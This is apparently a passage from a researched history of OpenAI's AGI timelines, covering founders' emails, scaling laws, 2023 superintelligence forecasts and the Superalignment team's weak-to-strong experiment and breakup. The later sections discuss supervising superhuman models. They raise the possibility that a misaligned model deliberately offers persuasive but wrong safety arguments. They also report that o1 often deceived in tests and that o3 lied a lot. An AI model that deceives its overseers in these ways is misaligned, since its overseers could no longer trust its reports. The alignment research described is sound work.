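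Brockman applied a similar test to Musk in his journal on 6 November. OpenAI printed long extracts from the entry in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to give context to the lines that Musk's lawyers had quoted. Zilis had asked how a non-profit could raise billions, since Musk would not give up his plans for Mars to pay for it. Brockman wondered why Musk wouldn't, "if he really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first" and change everything. It's a fair question, though Musk could have answered that he expected AGI soon but didn't expect OpenAI to build it.

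Brockman's own entry raises a similar question about him, because he put the laboratory's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". If hardware determines what researchers can discover, more money should have helped. Perhaps he meant only that OpenAI couldn't hire people or install machines any faster. Still, he doesn't seem to have thought that money was the only obstacle to AGI. None of the published extracts gives a year for AGI's arrival.

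### 2018: "≤10 years" and "0%"

Musk had worried since at least December 2016 that OpenAI would not catch up with DeepMind. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that evening with a plan for a major expansion. He wrote under the heading "Fundraising" that he and Sutskever could persuade respected people that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years".

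This is the clearest private timeline from anyone still running OpenAI today, but it is easy to read too much into it. Brockman was reporting what he could persuade other people of. He wrote "can", which commits him only to a possibility, and the period he gave does not end until January 2028. He was also in an optimistic mood, writing in the same email that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. Five and a half years later, the company set up a new team to work on controlling superintelligence and gave it four years. Fundraising also disappointed him. Altman testified that OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, half its goal, according to Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

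Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla the year before, also wrote to Musk that night. He strongly suspected that computing power would be necessary "and possibly even sufficient" to reach AGI, because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He had an interest of his own, since he thought OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, which would fund it. But he was not raising money for OpenAI, and his email shows that people outside that effort shared the laboratory's belief in compute.

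Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, called Karpathy "exactly right", and left the board in February. In a farewell talk, he told OpenAI's staff that he would work on AGI at Tesla. When they asked about safety, he said he would concentrate on catching up with DeepMind instead, according to Lopatto and Field's account of Brockman's testimony. That suggests he still thought there was little time. But he may not have been a good judge of progress. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk called a forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that "kids on the internet" could do better. Brockman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, so he had a reason to remember it this way.

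In April, Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter. Its definition of AGI referred to most economically valuable "creative" work, but the founders dropped the word "creative" before publication. Two weeks after the Charter came out, Zilis reported from a conversation with Altman that the Dota bot's sharp improvement was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. This account is third-hand, and she gave neither the old date nor the new one. It is still useful because it describes staff worried by a result rather than founders making a case to a donor.

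In his last comment that year, on 26 December, Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He said OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Zero was too low a probability for something like this, and OpenAI did become a serious rival to Google. But its resources also changed dramatically, so the forecast was not strictly wrong, given the condition he attached.

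### Private conviction or a case for money

One possible reading of these documents is that the founders expected AGI soon and hid this behind cautious public statements. In January 2018, Brockman told potential donors that AGI could happen within ten years. That June he told Congress only that AGI soon could not be ruled out, which was less informative than the ten-year figure. His testimony differs even more from Sutskever's July 2017 email, which said researchers would find the missing algorithm within a few years of getting the compute. Brockman testified that nobody knew whether AGI would need a breakthrough.

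The other reading is that the founders produced these timelines because they needed money. Sutskever's email leads up to a request for resources. He proposed that OpenAI go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5–6 million a year to run them, grow from 55 people to 200 by 2020, and perhaps secure exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras. He called funding "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control", and he was writing to the laboratory's main donor. A forecast that AGI may come soon if the donor pays for the computers helps the person asking for the money. Personal wealth was also at stake. In a 2025 deposition that Heath quotes, Brockman said that his primary motivation was the mission, but agreed that reaching $1 billion had been a secondary one.

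The best evidence that Sutskever's 2017 email was not pure salesmanship is his reply to Musk in February 2016, which said that AI was harder than Musk thought. If Sutskever had been willing to say anything for money, he would have agreed with Musk. But he had less reason to exaggerate in 2016 than in 2017, because OpenAI had just announced $1 billion in commitments and expected to spend very little of it. Between the two emails, he gained new evidence from Dota and a new need for money. The two are hard to separate, because the evidence that bigger experiments worked was also the reason OpenAI needed money to run them.

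The September 2017 confession, Brockman's journal and the worries that Zilis reported are therefore the most informative documents, because they were not pitches. They are consistent with OpenAI's leaders thinking that AGI might well come within ten years or so, finding that hard to take entirely seriously, and revising their estimates when a bot got better at a video game. Their public statements left out the numbers they used in private, which made AGI sound more remote than they thought it was. But nothing in the published record shows that any of them expected AGI by a particular year and concealed it.

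## 2019 to 2022: Microsoft's investment, scaling and the first staged forecasts

In 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the company's leaders began to say in public how far off AGI was, but they measured the distance in computing power, not years. Brockman gave no date for AGI in OpenAI's announcement of the investment on 22 July. He wrote only that the two companies would develop a platform within Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, "which will scale to AGI" (OpenAI, 2019).

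That phrase presupposes that AGI will come from larger versions of existing systems. As evidence, Brockman said that every year since 2012 had brought an advance in a new field, from vision to translation to writing, and that neural networks and growing computing power had driven all of them. He also defined AGI strictly, as a system that would master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one human. A system could outperform people at most paid work without matching Marie Curie, so AGI would probably arrive later by this standard than by the Charter's.

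In a Financial Times interview, which The Irish Times ran as *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*, Brockman said OpenAI was testing an old hypothesis, that a neural network roughly as big as the human brain could be trained to become an AGI. He said the company was about "five orders of magnitude" away from building one. He was probably comparing parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns in training, with synapses. GPT-2, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, had 1.5 billion parameters, and the 100 trillion synapses in Altman's 2015 footnote are about 67,000 times as many.

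The newspaper took Brockman to mean a computer 100,000 times more powerful. Reaching that would take a little under five years, until spring 2024, if compute doubled every 3.4 months, the pace OpenAI had reported in 2018. It would take until early 2028 if compute doubled every 6.2 months, as a later estimate found. Brockman gave neither date, and he was talking about a hypothesis that might be false.

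Size was also an unreliable guide to what AGI needed. In a later estimate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a researcher who had consulted more than 30 experts thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. The Fugaku supercomputer could already do about 400 times that. But the researcher saw up to a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain would take more than 10<sup>21</sup>, and warned that the right software might be very hard to create.

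Brockman told TechCrunch that OpenAI meant to spend the investment in under five years, "and possibly much sooner", according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft invests $1bn in OpenAI to develop Azure technologies*. This was a spending plan, not a forecast of when AGI would arrive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the New York Times that the investment might be spread over a decade or more. He compared AGI to his company's work on quantum computers, as a distant goal useful for setting direction.

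In that article, which The Irish Times ran as *How $1bn from Microsoft could help to mimic the brain*, Altman admitted that OpenAI might never build AGI. By October he sounded surer. "We figured out how to do it", he told a conference in San Francisco, and compared this to "figuring out how to go to the moon". According to *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019), he was referring to software that learns, such as the Dota 2 bot. The comparison doesn't indicate when AGI would arrive, since Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, 66 years before anyone walked on the moon. It does suggest that the rest was mostly a matter of engineering and money, and Altman said in the same appearance that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised.

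### The staff vote

OpenAI's employees voted each year on when AGI would arrive. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that "half the lab bets it is likely to happen within 15 years". That puts the median estimate at about 2034 or 2035, depending on when they voted.

The figure comes with little detail. Hao wrote that the estimates differed widely and that people mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond. The other half of the lab may have expected AGI in 2040, in 2100 or never. People who think AGI is impossible rarely join a company whose purpose is to build it, so the lab's estimates were probably earlier than the field's. The New York Times had reported the previous summer that most experts expected AGI to take decades or even centuries, if it came at all.

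Still, the vote is better evidence of what people at OpenAI expected than Brockman's private statement in January 2018 that AGI "can" happen within ten years. The staff had less reason to exaggerate than a founder addressing a donor. Half of them thought AGI likely within fifteen years, which is consistent with Brockman's claim.

### What the scaling laws predicted

Hao also placed OpenAI among researchers who thought the necessary techniques already existed and only had to be scaled up and assembled. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers produced the best evidence yet for the first half of that view. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and measured how well each model predicted unseen text.

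Their measure was the loss. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. A lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls as a power of three quantities:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup>, where N is the number of parameters

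L(D) = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / D)<sup>0.095</sup>, where D is the number of tokens in the training data

L(C) = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / C)<sup>0.050</sup>, where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days

Each formula applies when the other two quantities are not limiting the model. Because the exponents are small, improvement is steady but requires large increases in scale. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 per cent, and doubling the compute cuts it by about 3.4 per cent. With one petaflop/s-day of compute, the third formula gives a loss of 2.66, so the model typically gives the right token a probability of 7 per cent. With a thousand times as much compute, the loss is 1.88 and the probability 15 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

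This was much stronger evidence for scale than OpenAI's 2018 graph, which had mixed systems built for different tasks. This time the task stayed the same while compute varied by a factor of more than ten million. The researchers saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, though they wrote that it must flatten eventually. A laboratory could now train small models, extend the trend, and estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it.

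GPT-3 followed within months, with 175 billion parameters. That was more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, so OpenAI had covered two of Brockman's five orders of magnitude in about a year. Altman was still relying on the scaling laws in 2025, when he wrote that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains" (quoted in PC Gamer, *In a mere decade everyone on Earth will be capable of accomplishing*).

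### Why a predictable loss does not give a date

Altman said there that a model's "intelligence" roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict text. Nobody knows what loss a model would need to outperform people at most valuable work, or whether any loss would be low enough, so no point on the curve can be labeled "AGI".

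Even for a single skill, the loss curve is often a poor predictor. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls, and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Some abilities are hard to predict because small models all do equally badly at them, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. Still, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities if their training data has the same composition. This helps more with comparing two existing models than with predicting what a much better one will be able to do.

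The formulas also don't include time. A thousandfold increase in compute takes less than three years if compute doubles every 3.4 months, and more than five if it doubles every 6.2 months. The doubling rate depends on chip production and investment, which the scaling laws don't cover.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised laboratories to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, but their formulas have since been superseded. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule of thumb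 became about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two. Researchers also adopted a formula with a floor below which the loss cannot fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any such law as a local description of the experiments behind it, because the slope varies with the conditions.

The revision raises the estimated compute needed for Brockman's brain-sized network. Under the 2020 advice, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a network 100,000 times larger needs about 7 million times the compute. Under the 2022 advice, the power is 0.5 and the same network needs 10 billion times the compute. If compute doubled every 6.2 months from 2019, it would reach that level in about 2036, whereas the newspaper's figure of 100,000 times the compute would be reached in early 2028. But Chinchilla had also shown that a smaller network could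 do better than a larger one, which weakens the case for waiting until a network is as big as a brain. Forecasters who don't think size is decisive could therefore use the same result to support an earlier date.

### "Moore's Law for Everything"

In March 2021, Altman gave a timeline for AI's abilities in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Within five years, he wrote, "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten, they would do assembly-line work "and maybe even become companions". In the decades after that, they would do "almost everything", including making new scientific discoveries.

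The essay is mainly an argument for taxing companies and land to share the wealth AI creates with everyone, and Altman opened it by saying that the change was "coming sooner than most people believe". Because he wanted a new tax system, he had a reason to make the need for it sound close. Even so, the stages he predicted are fairly slow compared with his later forecasts. The stage at which AI would do "almost everything" is the nearest he came to describing AGI, and he put it after 2031, which fits the staff vote. He expected smart machines to help make smarter ones, in what he called "a recursive loop of innovation", but he described this as speeding up a revolution that would take decades. In 2015 he had worried that self-improving software might suddenly "go vertical".

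By March 2026, when the five years ended, people were routinely asking chatbots about their symptoms and lawyers were using them to read contracts, so the forecast came true as worded. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that scores predictions, counts it as a miss because professionals still had to supervise the systems, but Altman had not said they would work unsupervised. The site also gives the deadline as 2025, a year too early, and marks him down for his predictions about assembly-line work and companions, which he gave until 2031.

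A better objection is that the forecast was easy to meet. Programs that sorted legal documents and suggested diagnoses existed well before 2021. The new part would have been that the programs "can think", but Altman gave no test for that. Anyone who accepts that the chatbots of 2026 think should give him full credit, while others can say that he predicted something that had already happened.

The order of his stages looks wrong. AI systems have already proved new theorems, a kind of discovery he expected only in the decades after 2031, while robots still can't take over assembly-line work in general. He seems to have assumed that machines would learn to handle car parts before they did original mathematics, so anyone who used his stages to judge how close AGI was would have looked for the wrong signs of progress.

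### Would scale be enough?

The Microsoft deal immediately drew scepticism about AGI. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told the Financial Times that AGI was "not going to be a single box" and that any group with a single view of how cognition works would fail. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told the New York Times, "We are no closer to AGI than we have ever been". Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer then at Google, called AGI "too big a problem" and preferred to work on something he could see how to solve.

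Etzioni's claim was too strong even in 2019. An AGI would have to understand language, and machines had become much better at that, so they were closer to AGI in one respect even if deep learning could never provide the other abilities it needs. Hinton had changed his mind by 2023, when he left Google and warned that machines might soon outthink people. Hammond's objection is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how impressive the next model is. If cognition has several parts that work in different ways, a network could improve at some of them for years without ever acquiring the others.

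By then the opposite view had spread well beyond OpenAI. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" A commentary in Fortune (2025) quoted this as an example of the overconfidence behind the industry's spending plans. De Freitas listed making models safer and more efficient among the remaining work, but unlike Brockman in his testimony to Congress four years earlier, he did not allow that an idea might still be missing.

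The dispute over scaling continued after 2022. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence in 2026 that scaling would stop working, but quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", or large language models. The word "just" makes LeCun's claim hard to test. From 2024 OpenAI also trained its models by reinforcement learning to reason in steps before answering, and gave them tools such as web browsers. If those systems reach AGI, believers in scale and sceptics could still disagree about whether to credit the compute or these additions.

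## 2023: superintelligence within ten years, and a four-year plan to align it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, Altman set out how the company wanted AGI to arrive, and he now had a preference about its timing. He still gave no date, writing in a footnote that AGI "could happen soon or far in the future" and in the main text that progress "could hit a wall". As a forecast, this was no more informative than OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement.

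### Short timelines and a slow takeoff

In the footnote, Altman considered whether AGI would come soon or late, and whether the takeoff after it would be slow or fast. Of the four combinations, "many of us" at OpenAI thought the safest was short timelines with a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff would give researchers time to learn by experiment how to make the systems safe, and everyone else time to adapt. Short timelines leave less time to prepare, but Altman thought developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon, and he expected less of a "compute overhang".

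A compute overhang is computing power that already exists when AGI arrives and that developers can quickly put to use. Suppose the first AGI needs a $10 billion data centre and nobody has a larger one. A version ten times as large would cost $100 billion and take years to build, so construction would limit the speed of the takeoff. Suppose instead everyone stops working on AGI until chips are a hundred times cheaper. The same system would then need only $100 million of hardware, and dozens of companies could run a version a hundred times as large soon after the discovery, before anyone had time to react.

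In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that OpenAI had a related argument about algorithms in mind. If researchers work hard now, they will find most of the easy gains in efficiency. A slightly superhuman AI could then become much smarter only by getting more hardware, which is slow and conspicuous. If researchers hold back, the AI might find those gains itself and improve enormously on the machines it already has. Alexander attributed to OpenAI the view that the slightly superhuman stage is worth prolonging, because researchers could study truly dangerous abilities during it and the AI might help with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

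The main objection is that a company that speeds up AI research leaves alignment researchers less time. Alexander calls this "burning timeline." In 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected superintelligence in about 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which cut the time left for alignment from twenty years to eight, though Alexander suspected they had overreacted. Speeding up research now makes sense only if it gives researchers more time later, if that later time is much more valuable, and if companies then use it for safety.

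Alexander doubted all of these conditions. OpenAI's lead in language models had lasted only a few months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models. The alignment researchers he had talked to were already busy with existing models and didn't feel held up by a lack of better ones. He also pointed out that a company that wanted gradual change would release a system and wait for society and researchers to catch up before releasing the next. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot and released GPT-4, all within four months.

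Another weakness of the overhang argument is that early arrival reduces the overhang only if companies are already spending close to their limit. In early 2023 the largest training runs cost on the order of $100 million, and companies could afford to spend many times as much, as they soon did. If AGI had arrived in 2024, its developers could have scaled it up a long way just by spending more.

By February 2024, Altman was trying to expand the world's supply of AI chips. Lovely objected in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that, by Altman's reasoning a year earlier, more compute would make the transition to AGI more dangerous. The objection mostly holds, because a larger chip industry would let whoever built the first AGI scale it up faster, though a defender could answer that chips already in use are not an overhang. The footnote looks more like a justification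 for what OpenAI was already doing than its reason for doing it.

Altman wrote that AGI able to speed up its own progress might cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that even a transition that started slowly would probably be fast in its final stages. Two years earlier, in *Moore's Law for Everything*, he had described smart machines speeding up a revolution that would take decades. He now thought leading developers might have to agree to slow down at critical moments.

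### "Conceivable" within ten years

On 22 May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that it was "conceivable" that AI systems would surpass human experts in most fields by 2033, ten years later, and get through as much productive work as one of the biggest corporations of 2023.

The comparison with a corporation is more informative than the word "conceivable" because it describes an amount of work. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people, so if one copy of an AI system did as much as one employee, about two million copies could do as much work as Walmart's staff, even if none was smarter than a person. The other condition, beating experts in most domains, is close to what Brockman called AGI in 2019.

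The post defines superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI", but a large number of expert-level systems could fit its description of what might exist within ten years. "OpenAI expects superintelligence by 2033" is a poor summary because the post presents such systems as a possibility, not an expectation, and they might barely count as superintelligent.

The founders did propose strong measures. Governments could set up a project for the leading developers to join, or the developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. An international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The founders wanted to exempt weaker models because they thought the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies. The exemption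 suited OpenAI, which was selling such models, but it also followed from the founders' view that the great danger lay in future systems.

They also argued that superintelligence would be hard to prevent, because the cost of building it was falling every year, more and more groups were trying, and stopping them would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. If this is right, somebody will probably build it eventually, but it doesn't follow that it must come within ten years or that OpenAI had to be among the fastest. Their own proposal to limit yearly growth assumes that people can influence the date.

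### Four years to align superintelligence

Six weeks later, on 5 July 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*. They wrote, "While superintelligence seems far off now, we believe it could arrive this decade". The end of the forecast window had moved from May 2033 to about 2030, and the subject was now clearly superintelligence, a term they said they had chosen to stress a much higher capability level than AGI. But this may not have been a change of mind, because "conceivable" and "could" are both compatible with almost any probability. In a footnote, they said they were very uncertain how fast the technology would develop and had chosen to aim for the harder target.

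Leike and Sutskever aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which makes the deadline July 2027. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" to the effort over those four years. Leike and Sutskever called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed. By their own standard, they would also have to convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved.

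The problem was that OpenAI's main alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), depends on human judgement. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. If a superhuman model writes a million lines of complicated code, people can't reliably tell whether the code is safe or does what they asked, so their ratings become a poor guide for training.

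Leike and Sutskever wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it with vast amounts of compute, and use it to align more capable systems step by step, rather than have people align superintelligence directly. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast episode recorded in summer 2023, describes the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike admitted at the time that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people. He thought it was substantially easier to align the next generation of models, which could then help align the one after.

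To build the first automated researcher, the team would begin with a training method that still worked when people couldn't judge the answers. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, and researchers would study how models apply what they learn on tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. The team would then automatically search the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it would test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

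The plan's success depended largely on whether people could check alignment research they couldn't have done themselves. Checking is often easier than inventing, as with a mathematical proof, but a safety argument can be convincing and wrong, and a misaligned model might produce such arguments on purpose. Testing the team's methods on deliberately misaligned models was a sensible response, though passing the test would show only that the team could catch the kinds of misalignment it had thought to create.

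The deadline also implies that Leike and Sutskever thought the chance of superintelligence by about 2030 was large enough to justify using a fifth of the company's existing compute to prepare for it. They need not have thought it likely, since even an unlikely disaster can be worth preparing for.

The plan needed an AI that could do a human alignment researcher's job, early enough to finish the work by July 2027. If the work took a year, the AI had to exist by mid-2026. Alignment research is mostly machine learning research, so such a system could probably help make AI more capable too. Although Leike and Sutskever never stated it as a forecast, they were therefore betting that a roughly human-level AI researcher might exist within about three years, which is much more specific than "this decade".

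In October 2025, Altman set March 2028 as the target for a true automated AI researcher, eight months after the four-year alignment plan was due to finish. If aligning superintelligence required a system that good, OpenAI would not have it in time to meet the plan's deadline.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In December 2023 the team published its main experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). To study the supervision of superhuman models before any existed, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

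For each task, they first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They called their measure performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling performance − weak performance)

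If the small model gets 60 per cent of the answers right, and the large one gets 90 per cent after training on correct answers but 75 per cent after training on the small model's labels, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model trained on those labels does no better than the small one, and 1 means that it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. Burns and colleagues attributed this to what a large model already knows from pretraining. If it can write complicated code, it probably has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked, so the teacher only has to bring that knowledge out. But a student can also learn to copy its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited training data it should copy perfectly, and the PGR would fall to zero.

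The best results came from 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers had turned into two-way choices. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap. Rewarding GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even when they disagreed with the labels, raised the figure to nearly 80 per cent and brought its performance close to that of GPT-3.5. The same method slightly worsened the results of smaller student models.

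On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, the PGR could exceed 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, it fell as the student grew, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping to supervise a much smarter system. The researchers raised the PGR by using a series of models, each of which taught a somewhat larger one. This step-by-step approach was the idea behind the superalignment plan, but in early tests it helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on the third task.

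That task was reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of several chatbot answers people will prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. The researchers gained another 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student on the text of the conversations without the human preferences. This was the worst of the three results and the most relevant to how OpenAI aligned its chatbots, since reward models are central to RLHF.

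Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept, not solutions to deploy, and none of the methods worked in every setting. They concluded that simple RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. They measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences, and did not test what happens when a chatbot trains against a reward model and starts exploiting its mistakes.

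They also gave two reasons why the results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy a human supervisor's errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. And GPT-4's pretraining data probably included human answers to similar questions, whereas no text contains superhuman answers. The researchers partly answered the second worry by showing that an image model pretrained without labels also did much better than its weak teacher, the 2012 network AlexNet, though still on a task people can do.

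The experiment does not support any particular timeline. Leike, Sutskever and their colleagues wrote in their conclusion that a growing number of researchers found superhuman models this decade "increasingly plausible". This describes opinion in the field and is about as cautious as the July announcement.

### What followed the experiment

Later theory supported some of these worries. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher must be fairly accurate, its confidence must reflect how likely it is to be right, and the student must not train on its labels for too long. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, a 2026 analysis of four training methods on safety data, adds that a strong model can become confidently wrong where its teacher has blind spots, a failure that an average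 score can hide.

Another follow-up came from Anthropic, which Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had joined after working on the 2023 experiment. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents and described the results in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. According to Anthropic, two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached a PGR of 0.23. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder reported that there were nine copies, and that the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model. The models in Anthropic's original test were small, with 4 billion parameters for the student and half a billion for the teacher.

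In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extended the approach to ten known problems, such as deception. The automated researchers' methods beat ideas from 28 people with experience in alignment, though, according to the paper, the best researchers at leading laboratories might have done better. The study covers only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

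Three years after the superalignment announcement, AI systems were doing part of the job Leike and Sutskever had intended for them, so their implied timeline for the tool was not absurd. But these agents succeeded on tasks where a computer could score every attempt, and aligning superintelligence is hard largely because nobody has such a score for it.

### How the team ended

By then the team had long since disbanded. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman came back. Kahn's sources said his absence left the team without the one member who had enough influence to argue for its compute.

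Sutskever's departure became official on 14 May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" the next day, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, and explained why on 17 May. OpenAI disbanded the team a little over ten months into the four-year project and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. The company told Axios, in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, a change that had begun "weeks ago".

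Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for compute. Goldman (2024) quotes his parting advice to his colleagues, "Learn to feel the AGI", and his request that they act with the seriousness their work deserved. His reasons for leaving did not include a belief that AGI was remote.

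About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that its quarterly budgets never came close to the promised 20 per cent. They said senior managers routinely refused when the team asked for extra processors between budgets. Most said the problem got worse after November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. They all spoke anonymously, and some may have had grievances, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike had complained about compute under his own name.

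The pledge was also vague. One source said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until a large final instalment. It also covered only the compute OpenAI had "secured to date". If a company with 100 chips promises 20 of them and then grows to 1,000, it can keep its promise while giving the team only 2 per cent of its chips. If most of the compute was due at the end, OpenAI had not strictly broken the pledge by May 2024, since more than three years remained. That is a weak defence, because the company then dissolved the team the compute was for.

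OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the compute, but Altman and Brockman answered Leike publicly. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and said empirical understanding could guide the way. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. That is a reasonable approach to safety but a poor reason to close this team, whose best-known work was an experiment on real models.

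OpenAI remained ambitious about capabilities. On 28 May it announced a new safety and security committee, which had 90 days to develop recommendations. In the same post, Fortune (2024) reported, the company said it was training its next frontier model and expected it to bring "the next level of capabilities on our path to AGI". By August, Burns, Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had also left, according to Fortune (2024). Counting Leike and Sutskever, at least five of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had now gone.

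### The goal in 2026

OpenAI appears never to have withdrawn or renewed the four-year goal. In September 2026 the announcement was still on its website, with no note about the team's closure or the deadline. OpenAI does sometimes mark old posts as outdated. In October 2025 it added a notice to its February 2023 plan, which Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* preserves, but only about the company's structure.

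OpenAI kept some of the team's ideas without the four-year deadline. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable, which was the aim of the automated researcher. It also says it learns from releasing systems "rather than just theoretical principles", much as Altman and Brockman had said in reply to Leike.

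By the standard Leike and Sutskever set in 2023, the problem remains unsolved, because the field is not convinced. Leike has become more hopeful, and in January 2026 he published an essay titled *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. He had worried that heavy reinforcement learning would make models deceptive, and among early reasoning models, o1 often deceived in tests and o3 lied a lot. He still cautions in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved".

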